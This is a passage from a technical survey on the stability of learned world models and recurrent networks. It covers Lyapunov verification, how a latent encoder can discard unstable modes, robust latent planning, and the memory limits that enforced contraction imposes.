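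$$LV = \nabla V^{\top} f + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^{\top}\,\nabla^2 V\,\sigma\big),$$

so the solver also has to bound the second derivatives of the network.

Suppose $LV < 0$ at every state with $V \le c$ except the equilibrium. A path that leaves this set has $V = c$ at the moment it leaves. Since $V$ doesn't rise on average, $c$ times the probability of leaving is at most the starting value $V(x_0)$. The probability of staying inside is therefore at least $1 - V(x_0)/c$, which is 90% when $V(x_0)$ is a tenth of $c$ and falls to zero as $V(x_0)$ approaches $c$. Su and colleagues prove that the paths that stay inside converge.

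Their network fails the condition close to the equilibrium, so they use a quadratic function there and multiply the two probabilities. If the network's value at the start is half its limit, and the quadratic function's value is at most a fifth of its own limit on the set where it is first used, the guaranteed probability is $(1 - 0.5) \times (1 - 0.2) = 40\%$.

The test system was a noisy Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, run backwards in time. dReal confirmed a larger region for the network than for a quadratic function or for a polynomial found by a classical method. In simulations from a point outside the noise-free system's region of attraction, over 10% of 10,000 paths still converged, because noise can also push a state inwards. Su and colleagues give no run times and name high-dimensional systems as the main challenge.

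### A stability benchmark for the solvers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute statements about neural networks within a time limit. One benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov conditions. It contains a policy and a $V$ for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables (position, tilt and their rates of change). A small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion so the solvers don't have to handle sines.

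Each problem requires a proof on a randomly chosen ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. A proof on one ring doesn't establish a region of attraction, which would require proofs on rings that cover the region without gaps, as well as an argument for the centre. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers the related question of whether a policy keeps the state within a safe set, using nine control tasks with two to six state variables.

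The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, whose developers had also proposed LSNC-ReLU. Ladner and colleagues report that the best programs again used bound propagation with branching on graphics processors. They also found that eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. A computed proof therefore depends on the correctness of the solver. The organisers eventually want to require a written proof whenever a program claims that no violation exists.

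### Lyapunov critics in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has no equations to give to a solver. It can still train a Lyapunov critic, a network whose output $V$ should fall along the policy's trajectories. The ordinary critic, which estimates the total future cost, is a natural starting point. If $c(x)$ is the cost of one step, then $V(x(t)) = c(x(t)) + V(x(t+1))$, so $V$ falls at each step by the cost of that step.

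Most algorithms, however, discount future costs by a factor $\gamma < 1$. The equation becomes $V(x(t)) = c(x(t)) + \gamma V(x(t+1))$, and $V$ decreases only where the cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V$. For example, the system $x(t+1) = 1.05x(t)$ with cost $x^2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ has the finite value $V \approx 129x^2$ but diverges from every nonzero start. A low discounted cost therefore does not indicate stability, and the loss for a Lyapunov critic needs a separate term for the condition that $V$ decreases.

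To evaluate that condition, the agent has to know the state that follows an action. A recorded transition shows this only for the action that the agent took at the time. A world model $\hat f$ predicts it for the action that the current policy would choose:

$$\widehat{\Delta V}(x) = V\big(\hat f(x, \pi(x))\big) - V(x).$$

The agent averages the violations over sampled states and differentiates through the model to find how to change the policy. If the model is stochastic, the agent also averages over several predicted next states. Near the equilibrium, the effect of the model's error can exceed the true fall in $V$. Kashima and colleagues' condition has the same problem.

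Even with an exact model, passing a test on samples is evidence but not proof. With six state variables, a box a quarter as wide as the region in every direction occupies 0.024% of the volume, and 10,000 random samples all miss it about 9% of the time. The policy may also steer many starting states into that box.

A solver could check the states between the samples if the critic, policy and world model were combined into one network, as in the drone benchmark. But latent world models are far larger than that drone model. The latent state in Manek and Kolter's video experiment has 320 dimensions, so cutting each axis in half once would give about $10^{96}$ pieces.

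## Does stability in the model carry over to the real system?

When a solver checks a policy together with a world model, its proof applies to the model. Before relying on that proof for a real machine, an engineer has to separate three claims, none of which implies the next: the model's rollouts are stable under given actions, a policy stabilises the model, and the same policy stabilises the real system.

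An engineer might fit the earlier unstable machine, $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)$, with a model whose structure limits the factor on $x$ to 0.95. The model becomes $x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + u(t)$, and its rollouts stay bounded under any bounded actions. But the policy $u = 0.1x$ raises the factor to 1.05 and makes the model diverge. To rule this out, the engineer has to check the model and the policy together, for example with the small-gain condition or a solver's proof. The policy $u = 0$ passes such a check because the model then shrinks the state by 5% a step, but the real machine diverges. The policy $u = -0.5x$ stabilises both, with a factor of 0.45 in the model and 0.7 in the machine.

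Stable rollouts aren't necessary either. An accurate model of this machine diverges without feedback, and the designer learns from that divergence that feedback is needed.

### The margin for model error

To get from the model to the machine, we need a bound on the difference between them. Let $\hat f$ be the model, $f$ the real system and $\pi$ the policy. Suppose the modelled loop shrinks every state by at least a factor $r$, so $\|\hat f(x,\pi(x))\| \le r\|x\|$, and the model's error under the policy is at most $d\|x\|$. Adding and subtracting the model's prediction gives

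$$\|x(t+1)\| \le \|\hat f(x,\pi(x))\| + \|f(x,\pi(x)) - \hat f(x,\pi(x))\| \le (r + d)\|x(t)\|.$$

The real loop is therefore stable if $r + d < 1$. With $r = 0.95$ and $d = 0.1$, the sum is 1.05, so the real loop may grow by 5% a step although the modelled one shrinks by 5%. The real loop may also be stable, because the error could instead reduce the factor to 0.85. In the opening example $d$ is 0.25, so a policy has to bring the modelled factor below 0.75 to meet this condition.

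A low $r$ doesn't guarantee a large margin, because $d$ also depends on the policy. Suppose the model has the machine's factor of 1.2 right but the motor is twice as strong as the model assumes, so the real system is $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 2u(t)$. The policy $u = -1.2x$ brings the state to zero in one step in the model. On the machine it overshoots, giving $x(t+1) = -1.2x(t)$, which diverges. The gentler policy $u = -0.5x$ multiplies the state by 0.7 at each step in the model and by 0.2 on the machine.

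The bound $d\|x\|$ also requires the model to be exactly right at the equilibrium, which a trained network rarely is. If the error is instead at most a constant $e$, then $\|x(t+1)\| \le r\|x(t)\| + e$, which is the inequality for rollout errors with $r$ in place of $L$. The effect of the starting state fades, and the state ends up within $e/(1-r)$ of the equilibrium but need not reach it. For $r = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$, this distance is 0.2, twenty times the one-step error. If the error bound holds only within a radius $R$ of the equilibrium, the state must also be unable to leave that region, which requires $rR + e \le R$. For $r = 0.95$ and $R = 1$, the error can be at most 0.05.

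Finding a trustworthy $d$ or $e$ is the hard part. The error can be measured only for recorded states and actions, and a new policy produces others. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this in *Biased Dreams* (2026) on the recurrent latent model behind the Dreamer agents, using five extra networks and four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from the latent states on which the networks disagreed most. The disagreement soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, but the predicted body positions moved further from the simulator's under the same actions. The model also overestimated reward in rollouts from random starts.

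Their plots, which they present as qualitative observations, suggest a reason. The rollouts drifted towards regions of latent space that the training data covered well, where the networks' predictions agree. The weather model Aurora did something similar when it turned noise back into plausible weather, which helps if the aim is realistic statistics. But if a robot is about to fall and its model drifts back to ordinary running, the policy is trained on a stable rollout that doesn't show the danger.

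### What the encoder leaves out

In a latent world model, the margin applies to the latent state $z$, so a small $z$ must imply a small physical state for the guarantee to carry over to the real system. This holds if the encoder scales every distance by at least some factor $\mu > 0$, because a latent state within $\rho$ of the equilibrium's encoding then corresponds to a physical state within $\rho/\mu$ of the equilibrium. If the encoder's output does not change along some direction of the physical state, then $\mu = 0$ and the latent guarantee does not bound the physical state along that direction.

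Consider a machine with two modes and one motor:

$$x_1(t+1) = 1.2x_1(t) + a(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t) + a(t).$$

If the encoder keeps only $z = x_2$, the latent model $z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + a(t)$ predicts $z$ perfectly for any actions and any horizon, so $r + d$ is 0.5 when the policy takes no action. The latent state then halves at every step. Meanwhile, $x_1$ grows by a factor of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, in 50 steps, so an initial offset of 0.001 grows to about 9.1.

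A better latent policy can't fix this. Two runs that start with the same $x_2$ but with values of $x_1$ that differ by 0.001 produce the same latent states, so the policy chooses the same actions in both, even if it uses the entire history. The gap in $x_1$ still grows by 20% a step, so at most one of the runs can converge.

In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for linear systems. They assume that feedback from the full state could stabilise the system and that the raw observations reveal that state. A controller that sees only the latent states can then stabilise the system if and only if every mode whose eigenvalue has magnitude one or more shows up in the history of latent states. The encoder can discard the other modes, which decay on their own. A mode that must be preserved need not show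 up in each latent state. For example, an encoder may keep a cart's position and drop its velocity, because successive positions reveal the velocity.

The "if" part of the proof constructs the controller. An observer runs a copy of the system and corrects it using the difference between the actual latent state and the one the copy predicts. If every unstable or marginal mode is visible in the latent state, the designer can choose the correction so that the estimation error decays to zero, and ordinary feedback on the estimate then stabilizes the system. The construction uses the true system matrices, so it shows that a controller exists but not that training will find one.

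Standard training does not guarantee a suitable encoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns an encoder and a predictor together by predicting the next latent state rather than the next image. If prediction were the only objective, the encoder could map every image to the same latent state, which would be useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) prevents this with one extra loss term, SIGReg, which projects the latent states onto random directions (1,024 by default) and penalises each projection for differing from a standard Gaussian.

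Toso and colleagues show that both terms can be at their minimum even when the encoder discards every unstable mode. In the example above, if $x_2$ is Gaussian in the training data, the encoder can simply output $x_2$ divided by its standard deviation. The latent state then has exactly the required distribution and is perfectly predictable. Keeping $x_1$ instead could give an equally low loss, so the loss does not favour the mode that matters for control.

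The argument holds only if there are fewer latent dimensions than state variables. If there were equally many and the encoder were linear, the regulariser would prevent the loss of information, because the latent state can have the same spread in every direction only if the encoder keeps every direction of the system's state.

Toso and colleagues also trained a linear model on a system with an unstable mode of 1.25 and a stable mode of 0.85. The model observed six numbers, a linear function of the system's state, and compressed them to one latent number. The starting states varied thirty times more along the stable mode than along the unstable one, as in data from a machine whose operators keep it near equilibrium. The model trained with SIGReg learned a direction far from the unstable mode, and feedback designed using this model failed to stabilise the system. The same happened with a linearised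 cart and pole, compressed from four numbers to three.

### Reconstructing the actions

Their remedy replaces the regulariser with another task. A decoder receives the latent states at the start and end of a window of $H$ steps and must recover all the actions in between. An encoder that gives every image the same latent state fails this task, so the new loss also prevents total collapse.

For a linear system with transition matrix $A$, action matrix $B$ and a linear map $F$ from the physical to the latent state, unrolling $H$ steps gives, up to a constant,

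$$z_H = FA^Hx_0 + F\big(A^{H-1}Ba_0 + \dots + Ba_{H-1}\big).$$

For a fixed starting state, if an affine decoder recovers every action sequence exactly, no two sequences can lead to the same $z_H$. But if the encoder discarded a direction that some nonzero sequence can reach from zero, adding that sequence to another would leave $z_H$ unchanged. Exact reconstruction therefore means the encoder keeps every direction reachable within $H$ steps, provided the training actions vary freely enough.

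How much this protects depends on $H$. With $H = 1$ in the two-mode example, the encoder that keeps only $x_2$ passes the test, since $a = z(1) - 0.5z(0)$ recovers the action exactly. One action always pushes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so the theorem protects the direction $(1, 1)$ but not $x_1$ alone. With $H = 2$, the end state contains $1.2a_0 + a_1$ in $x_1$ and $0.5a_0 + a_1$ in $x_2$. An encoder that keeps both coordinates therefore preserves enough information to recover the two actions, while one that outputs a single number does not.

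This limit applies to any machine with one motor. An action sequence needs at least as many steps as there are controllable modes to excite one mode and leave the rest at zero, and recovering that sequence exactly takes at least as many latent dimensions. The linearised cart and pole needs four steps, but its latent state had three dimensions, so the theorem doesn't explain why action reconstruction recovered the unstable direction there, as it had on the two-mode system. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that exact reconstruction is impossible when the actions outnumber the latent dimensions, and they use the loss as a soft preference.

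A second theorem suggests why the preference may favour unstable modes. The effect of an early push grows over time in an unstable mode and fades in a stable one. The controllability Gramian, $\sum_k A^kBB^{\top}(A^k)^{\top}$, adds up the squared effects of all pushes, and its leading directions converge to the unstable subspace as $H$ grows. The theorem excludes eigenvalues of magnitude one and makes further assumptions about growth rates. In the two-mode example, the leading direction is about 25 degrees from the unstable mode at $H = 3$ and less than 2 degrees from it at $H = 10$.

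A larger trace is easier to detect through noise, but it doesn't always lower the loss. For example, with one latent number, two steps and no noise, an encoder that keeps only $x_1$ has the same best possible reconstruction error as one that keeps only $x_2$ if the actions are independent and equally variable.

### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

All of this theory is for linear systems, so the evidence for nonlinear ones comes from simulation. Toso and colleagues trained models with 192 latent dimensions on three tasks, using a window of three steps. In CartPole, a controller has to keep a pole upright on a cart. The most direct test uses linear feedback computed from the learned predictor, linearised at the upright position. Two other controllers search the nonlinear model for good action sequences, one by sampling and the other by following gradients, and both replan from new observations.

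| Training of the CartPole model | Linear feedback | Steps near upright | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, both | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The second column gives the average share of the 300 steps that the linear controller kept the state near upright, and the other columns give success rates over ten trials. Linear feedback failed completely without action reconstruction and succeeded completely with it. But the planners succeeded without it, so the SIGReg models can't have lost the unstable mode altogether. Linear feedback failed because of how their predictors behaved near the equilibrium, which is a different problem from the one in the linear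 theory. The mode would have been hard to lose here anyway, because the encoder received the cart's and pole's true positions and velocities along with the images.

Other tests separate the two problems. When the models received only the physical state, action reconstruction with a simple feedforward predictor gave 0% success under linear feedback and 100% with the sampling planner. Using a transformer predictor raised success under linear feedback to 80%. When the researchers removed the physical state from models with a frozen, pretrained image encoder, all three versions, including one that reconstructed actions, failed with every controller. These experiments therefore don't show that the method can recover an unstable mode from images alone.

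Walker2D is a two-legged walker whose gait is a cycle that needs constant correction. It travelled 14.4 metres on average when planning used the true simulator, 9.2 with the action-reconstruction model, and 0.1 and 0.7 with the two SIGReg models. The action-reconstruction model's rollouts under a trained walking policy also kept the cyclic motion of the hip. However, the planner started its search from that trained policy, so it didn't have to find a walking gait from scratch. The walker's torso also ended at a height of 0.92 metres with this model, well below the 1.21 reached with the simulator.

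PointMaze, in which a point moves through a U-shaped maze, has no unstable mode that a model could fail to capture. With the sampling planner, every model trained from scratch succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials, with or without action reconstruction. Each entry comes from ten trials and only one training seed is listed, so differences of this size are little evidence that the models differ.

### High reward from an unfaithful model

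If a policy does well on the real task, it is tempting to conclude that its world model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this directly. They call a latent model faithful if it meets two conditions. With $\phi$ for the map from the true state $s$ to the latent state, the first is

$$\hat f(\phi(s), a) = \phi(f(s, a)),$$

so that predicting in latent space gives the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding. The second is that $\phi$ never gives two states the same latent state.

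They measure the first condition by rolling the model forward on recorded actions and comparing its prediction with the encoding of what happened. The score, latent rollout consistency, is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a model no better than guessing the average. They test the second condition by training a separate network to predict the physical state from the latent state. Both tests are necessary because the encoder that keeps only $x_2$ scores 100% on consistency at every horizon, and only the second test shows that it has lost $x_1$.

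They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, with four seeds for most settings. The table shows some of the results for CartPole, in a harder version where the pole must be swung up from below. In the image versions, the models received a single frame and the true velocities.

| Model | Input | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | physical state | 81.9% | 871 |
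| TD-MPC2 | physical state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | image and velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | physical state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | image and velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward even when its 30-step predictions were nearly worthless. Its policy and value networks learn from reward and receive a fresh observation at every step, so they can compensate for the model's errors. LeWorldModel has no such networks and depends on planning, but it did badly even with a consistency of 94%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which they measured consistency.

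The comparison somewhat favours LeWorldModel over TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The test used random actions, and half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random policy, while the other two trained on data they had collected while optimizing for reward. A model can be accurate near its policy's usual path and inaccurate elsewhere. Even so, a stability proof for TD-MPC2's latent model would give little assurance about the real pole's behaviour over the region tested.

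Much of the inaccuracy came from velocity, which a single image doesn't show. Models trained on images recovered positions well and velocities less well, and supplying the velocities to TD-MPC2 with three-frame input raised its ten-step consistency from 30% to 81%. This matters for stabilisation because the unstable mode of an upright pole combines its angle with its angular velocity. But missing information wasn't the only cause. When the researchers passed the full physical state through a fixed, invertible scrambling network, LeWorldModel solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. They describe their results as counterexamples, so the results show that a model can succeed without being accurate, but not that all latent models are inaccurate.

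Stabilising a system also doesn't require a faithful model. A model that drops a fast-decaying mode isn't faithful, but according to a theorem by Toso and colleagues, its latent state can still be enough for control.

### Planning against latent disturbances

If the model's error can't be removed, a policy can allow for it by preparing for the worst prediction within some range. For a physical model, an engineer would choose the range directly, for instance by setting a maximum wind force. A latent coordinate has no such physical meaning, and a small change to it may produce a state that couldn't occur. LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), sets the range from data instead. It works with models that predict a probability distribution for the next latent state.

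An adversary may replace that distribution with another, within two limits. The relative entropy between the two must stay below a threshold, and a separate detector must rarely flag the resulting states as unlike the training data. To set the relative-entropy threshold, Seo and Bajcsy take held-out recordings and compare each prediction with the encoding of the observation that followed. They record the largest discrepancy in each trajectory and set the threshold so that, say, 99% of trajectories stay below it. By a standard result in conformal prediction, a new trajectory then stays within the threshold at every step with probability at least 99%, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

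Two networks then compete inside the world model. One perturbs the predictions to cause a failure, and the other chooses actions to avoid it. This produces a safety filter that lets the robot's usual policy act unless its next action could lead to failure under the worst plausible predictions.

Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle, using only images. They knew the true dynamics, so they could compute the correct answer. When a hidden disturbance could reverse the steering, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 11.4% with ordinary predictions to 3.8%. When the disturbance pushed the car's position instead, the rate fell from 21.8% to 2.1%. A simpler method, which prepares for the worst of ten random predictions, had failure rates of 6.1% and 3.4%, so it did almost as well in the second case. Less pessimistic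 filters, which judged an action by the average of its worst 5 to 50% of outcomes, still failed 8.4% to 19.7% of the time in that case. With a real robot arm, Seo and Bajcsy report that LUCID cut failures from 44% to 13%.

The probability guarantee is narrower than these results. It assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the recordings, but a new policy visits different states. Training also enforces the two limits through penalties, so the adversary can exceed them or miss the worst case within them. The adversary can also act only on what the latent state contains. For the encoder that keeps only $x_2$, calibration would measure no prediction error, so the robust policy would be trained against no disturbance even though $x_1$ would grow.

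## What does enforced stability cost?

Contraction removes errors from a rollout, but it also removes differences that carry information, such as whether a robot has already picked up a part. It also rules out some kinds of behaviour. How much these losses matter depends mainly on whether the effects of the real system's past states fade over time.

### Memory

In a model that contracts by a factor $r$ per step, the effect of any one input fades. If two runs receive different inputs at one step and identical inputs afterwards, the gap between their states after $k$ more steps is at most $r^k$ times its initial size. Keeping 1% of the gap after 1,000 steps requires $r^{1000} \ge 0.01$, so $r$ must be at least about 0.9954. Raising $r$ also loosens the bound on a long rollout's error, from 10 times the one-step error at $r = 0.9$ to about 218 times at $r = 0.9954$. A later layer could amplify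 the remaining 1% of the signal, but it would amplify any noise too.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, compare a contracting network with a truncated copy that starts from the zero state and reads only the last $k$ inputs. The copy is a feed-forward network, since its output depends on a fixed number of inputs. Suppose each input moves the state by at most $B$, and a zero input leaves the zero state unchanged. The full network's state then never exceeds $B/(1-r)$, so this is also the largest possible gap when the copy starts, and the gap shrinks by $r$ at every step. The two states agree to within $\epsilon$ if

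$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(B/((1-r)\epsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/r)}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 66 inputs are enough for $r = 0.9$, 917 for $r = 0.99$ and about 11,500 for $r = 0.999$. Miller and Hardt also prove that gradient descent finds nearly the same weights for both networks if the learning rate falls as $1/t$, which is faster than is usual in practice.

They then trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs on four tasks and retrained each one with a stability constraint, without retuning the other settings. Higher scores are better on the travel queries, and lower scores are better on the other tasks.

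| Task | Plain network | Plain, stable | LSTM | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (loss) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling travel queries (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

When a stable model does as well on a task as an unstable one, Miller and Hardt infer that either the task doesn't need long memory or the unstable model doesn't have it. The second possibility matters in word prediction, where the two plain networks did about equally well but the unconstrained LSTM did far better than both. The plain networks' equal scores are therefore little evidence of what the task requires. The constraint on the plain network also set no minimum margin, so a network with $r = 0.999$ counts as stable even though it can keep 1% of a signal for 4,600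 steps.

The constraint raised the LSTM's perplexity by 18%. An LSTM multiplies its stored values at each step by a forget gate between 0 and 1, and the paper's conditions limit the other weights based on the gate's highest value. If that value is 0.9, a stored number can fall to 1% of its original size in 44 steps, yet the absolute weights in each row of the gate's recurrent matrix must add up to less than $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$, so the gate can hardly respond to the network's own state. These conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a looser constraint might raise perplexity less.

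Miller and Hardt argue that enforcing stability sacrifices little performance, because the unconstrained LSTMs also forget. On real text, they searched for the pairs of states that separated most and found that the character model contracted over about 80 steps and the word model over about 100. Such a search can miss the worst pair, and even a complete search would show only that a good network can contract on typical text, not how to enforce contraction without losing accuracy. Instability helped on short musical sequences, where an unconstrained network that stretched some differences about 3.5 times per step scored better on test data, but the advantage disappeared with longer sequences.

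### The curse of memory

Some dependencies fade more slowly than any exponential. If the influence of an event $j$ steps ago is proportional to $j^{-1.5}$, it falls by a factor of 2.8 between steps 100 and 200, whereas $0.95^j$ falls by a factor of 169. A recurrent network can approximate the slower decay by summing exponentials with increasingly long lifetimes. Wang, Li and Li (2023) show in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that this approximation becomes fragile.

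A system's memory can be measured by switching on a constant input and recording how fast the output is still changing at time $t$. An approximation is called stable here if its error goes to zero as the network gets wider and depends continuously on weight changes up to some fixed size $\beta_0$. According to one theorem, if tanh networks with bounded weights can stably approximate a target, and the perturbed networks' memories fade uniformly, the target's memory must decay exponentially. This limit is known as the curse of memory.

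Enforcing stability limits how long a model can retain information, as a single linear component $\dot h = -\lambda h$ shows. Changing the weight by $\beta$ can turn $-\lambda$ into $-\lambda + \beta$, so the component stays stable only if $\lambda > \beta$. For every component to remain stable under such a change, all of them must decay faster than $e^{-\beta t}$. Approximating power-law memory requires values of $\lambda$ close to zero, where a tiny weight change can cause exponential growth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fitting a target with power-law memory took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for exponential memory, and wider networks tolerated only smaller weight changes.

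Wang and Li (2024), in *StableSSM*, prove a similar result for state-space models, so placing nonlinear layers between linear recurrences doesn't remove the limit. It does help to train a parameter $w$ and set $\lambda = e^w$. Changing $w$ by at most $\beta$ then multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor between $e^{-\beta}$ and $e^{\beta}$, so $\lambda$ can approach zero but never cross it. For a component with a lifetime $1/\lambda$ of 1,000, changing $w$ by at most 0.1 gives a lifetime between 905 and 1,105. Subtracting 0.1 directly from $\lambda = 0.001$ would instead make the component grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$ over 1,000 units of time.

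Wang and Li call a reparameterisation stable if

$$\lambda\int_0^\infty \big|e^{-\tilde\lambda t} - e^{-\lambda t}\big|\,dt \le g(\beta)$$

for every $w$ and every perturbed value $\tilde\lambda$, where $g$ is continuous and $g(0) = 0$. For $\lambda = e^w$, the left side is $|\lambda/\tilde\lambda - 1|$, which is at most $e^\beta - 1$ however long the lifetime. The Linear Recurrent Unit's double exponential is the discrete-time version.

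The model can represent exactly the same functions after the change, and every finite model still forgets exponentially. However, the change improves the model's tolerance to weight changes as the lifetimes grow. Wang and Li prove this for linear targets when only the recurrent weights change, and outline an extension to nonlinear targets.

Gradients can also become large near the stability boundary. Wang and Li's upper bound on gradient size grows as the square of the lifetime if training adjusts $\lambda$ directly, and in proportion to the lifetime if $\lambda = e^w$. They propose $\lambda = 1/(w^2 + 0.5)$, which makes the bound proportional to $w$. At a lifetime of 1,000, the three bounds are 1,000,000, 1,000 and 63 times the same constant. The discrete-time version sets the multiplier to $1 - 1/(w^2 + 0.5)$, which equals $-1$ at $w = 0$ and so touches the stability boundary.

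The practical gain was mostly a wider choice of learning rates. On handwritten digits, direct training failed at a learning rate of 0.005, while the exponential and the new formula gave almost identical test losses of 0.0238 and 0.0235. At a rate of 0.05, the exponential's average loss rose to 0.87, with a large spread over three runs, while the new formula's rose only to 0.09. On the six tasks of the Long Range Arena, the new formula averaged 86.5% and the exponential 86.1%.

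### How close to the boundary a model must be

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, turns the curse into a lower bound on forecasting error. The target is a weighted sum of past random shocks, in which the shock at lag $j$ has weight $cj^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. The model is a nonlinear recurrent network that contracts by a factor $\rho$ at every state. If a shock moves the state by at most $K$ times its size and the output layer stretches distances by at most $M$, the model's average response to the shock at lag $j$ is at most $MK\rho^{j-1}$. Beyond some lag this limit falls below $cj^{-\alpha}$, and the model must miss part of the target. With $\delta = -\ln\rho$ as the distance from the boundary, the expected squared error is at least

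$$C\left(\frac{\delta}{\ln(e/\delta)}\right)^{2\alpha - 1}$$

for small $\delta$, with a constant $C$ that depends on $c$, $K$, $M$ and $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1.5$ the exponent is 2. Ignoring the logarithm, lowering this floor a hundredfold requires a margin ten times smaller.

The floor can be very low. With $c = KM = 1$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limit on the response drops below the target only after about 1,040 steps, and the part of the target beyond that point accounts for less than a millionth of its variance. The floor therefore matters mainly when forecasts must be very accurate, contraction is stronger, or $K$ and $M$ are tightly limited.

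Song's experiments separate the effect of the memory's shape from that of its length. A diagonal state-space model with a fixed $\rho$ left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained for a target that decayed exponentially at the rate $\rho$, 1.1% for a power law, and 4.5% for an exponential slower than $\rho$. The difficulty therefore comes from a target that outlasts the model's contraction, which is not unique to power laws. Moving $\rho$ towards one kept improving the diagonal model, but a gated network soon stopped improving, so being near the stability boundary is necessary but not sufficient.

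Model size is a smaller obstacle for this target. The number of linear states needed grows only as the square of log(1/error), so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes roughly four times as many states.

### Switches, cycles and chaos

Under a constant input, a contracting model has exactly one resting state. If $a$ and $b$ were both at rest, then

$$\|a - b\| = \|f(a) - f(b)\| \le r\|a - b\|,$$

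which is possible only if $a = b$. A resting state does exist, because each move is at most $r$ times as long as the previous one and the state therefore converges. A self-sustained cycle is impossible for a similar reason, since two points on it would have to approach each other forever and yet return to their original distance after every lap. Contraction also rules out chaos, though a contracting model can still follow a rhythm or chaotic motion in its input.

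Training on single steps can hide the errors that enforced stability causes over long rollouts. Suppose a switch rests at $-1$ or $1$ when nobody touches it. A model with $r = 0.99$ can make predictions from these two positions that are at most 1.98 apart, so it could predict $-0.99$ and $0.99$, an error of only 0.01 each. The model $x(t+1) = 0.99x(t)$ does this, but after 500 steps its rollouts from both positions are within 0.01 of zero, where the real switch never rests. A model that contracts only near each position can represent the switch, because states between the two positions can still move apart.

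Prescribing a stable equilibrium for a system that doesn't have one causes a similar bias. Suppose the true system moves in circles around the origin at one radian per unit of time, and the model uses Manek and Kolter's layer with $V = \|x\|^2$. The layer adds an inward velocity of $\alpha/2$ times the radius. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is only 0.5% of the true speed, but after 1,000 units of time the model's trajectory has shrunk to less than 1% of its original radius.

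Learning a different $V$ can't remove the bias. On the true orbit, $V$ returns to its starting value after each lap, but in the model it must shrink to at most $e^{-\alpha T}$ times that value, where $T$ is the time a lap takes. Lowering $\alpha$ only slows this decay. This is consistent with the earlier test on flow past a cylinder, where the model with a stable equilibrium lost the oscillation. If the real system does settle, as in the test with two power generators, forcing global convergence can reduce accuracy very little.

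### The best Lipschitz limit for planning

A limit on the Lipschitz constant can be looser than contraction, since it may be above one. Asadi and colleagues found that policies earned the most reward when their world model had an intermediate limit. Their bound on the value function, the total discounted reward expected from a state, helps to explain this. If the one-step error is at most $\Delta$ at every state, the reward has Lipschitz constant $K_R$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then

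$$|V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{model}}| \le \frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}, \qquad \gamma K < 1,$$

where $K$ is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system. For $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma K)$ is 6.9 at $K = 0.9$, 20 at $K = 1$ and 400 at $K = 1.05$.

A tight limit lowers this factor but raises $\Delta$ if the real system stretches distances more than the limit allows. A limit of one, for example, would rule out an accurate model of CartPole's nearly upright pole. Loosening the limit beyond the real system's constant doesn't raise the factor further, because the formula uses the smaller of the two. But it can still raise $\Delta$, which must also cover states between the training data, where a less constrained network can be further off. The best limit therefore depends on the system and the data.

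*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) studies the same trade-off as Asadi and colleagues, but limits the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the value network instead of the dynamics model. If the model's predicted state is off by $\epsilon$, the resulting error in the value is at most $L\epsilon$. A lower $L$ reduces this bound but leaves fewer functions with which to fit the values, so the paper's theorem also suggests that an intermediate $L$ is best.

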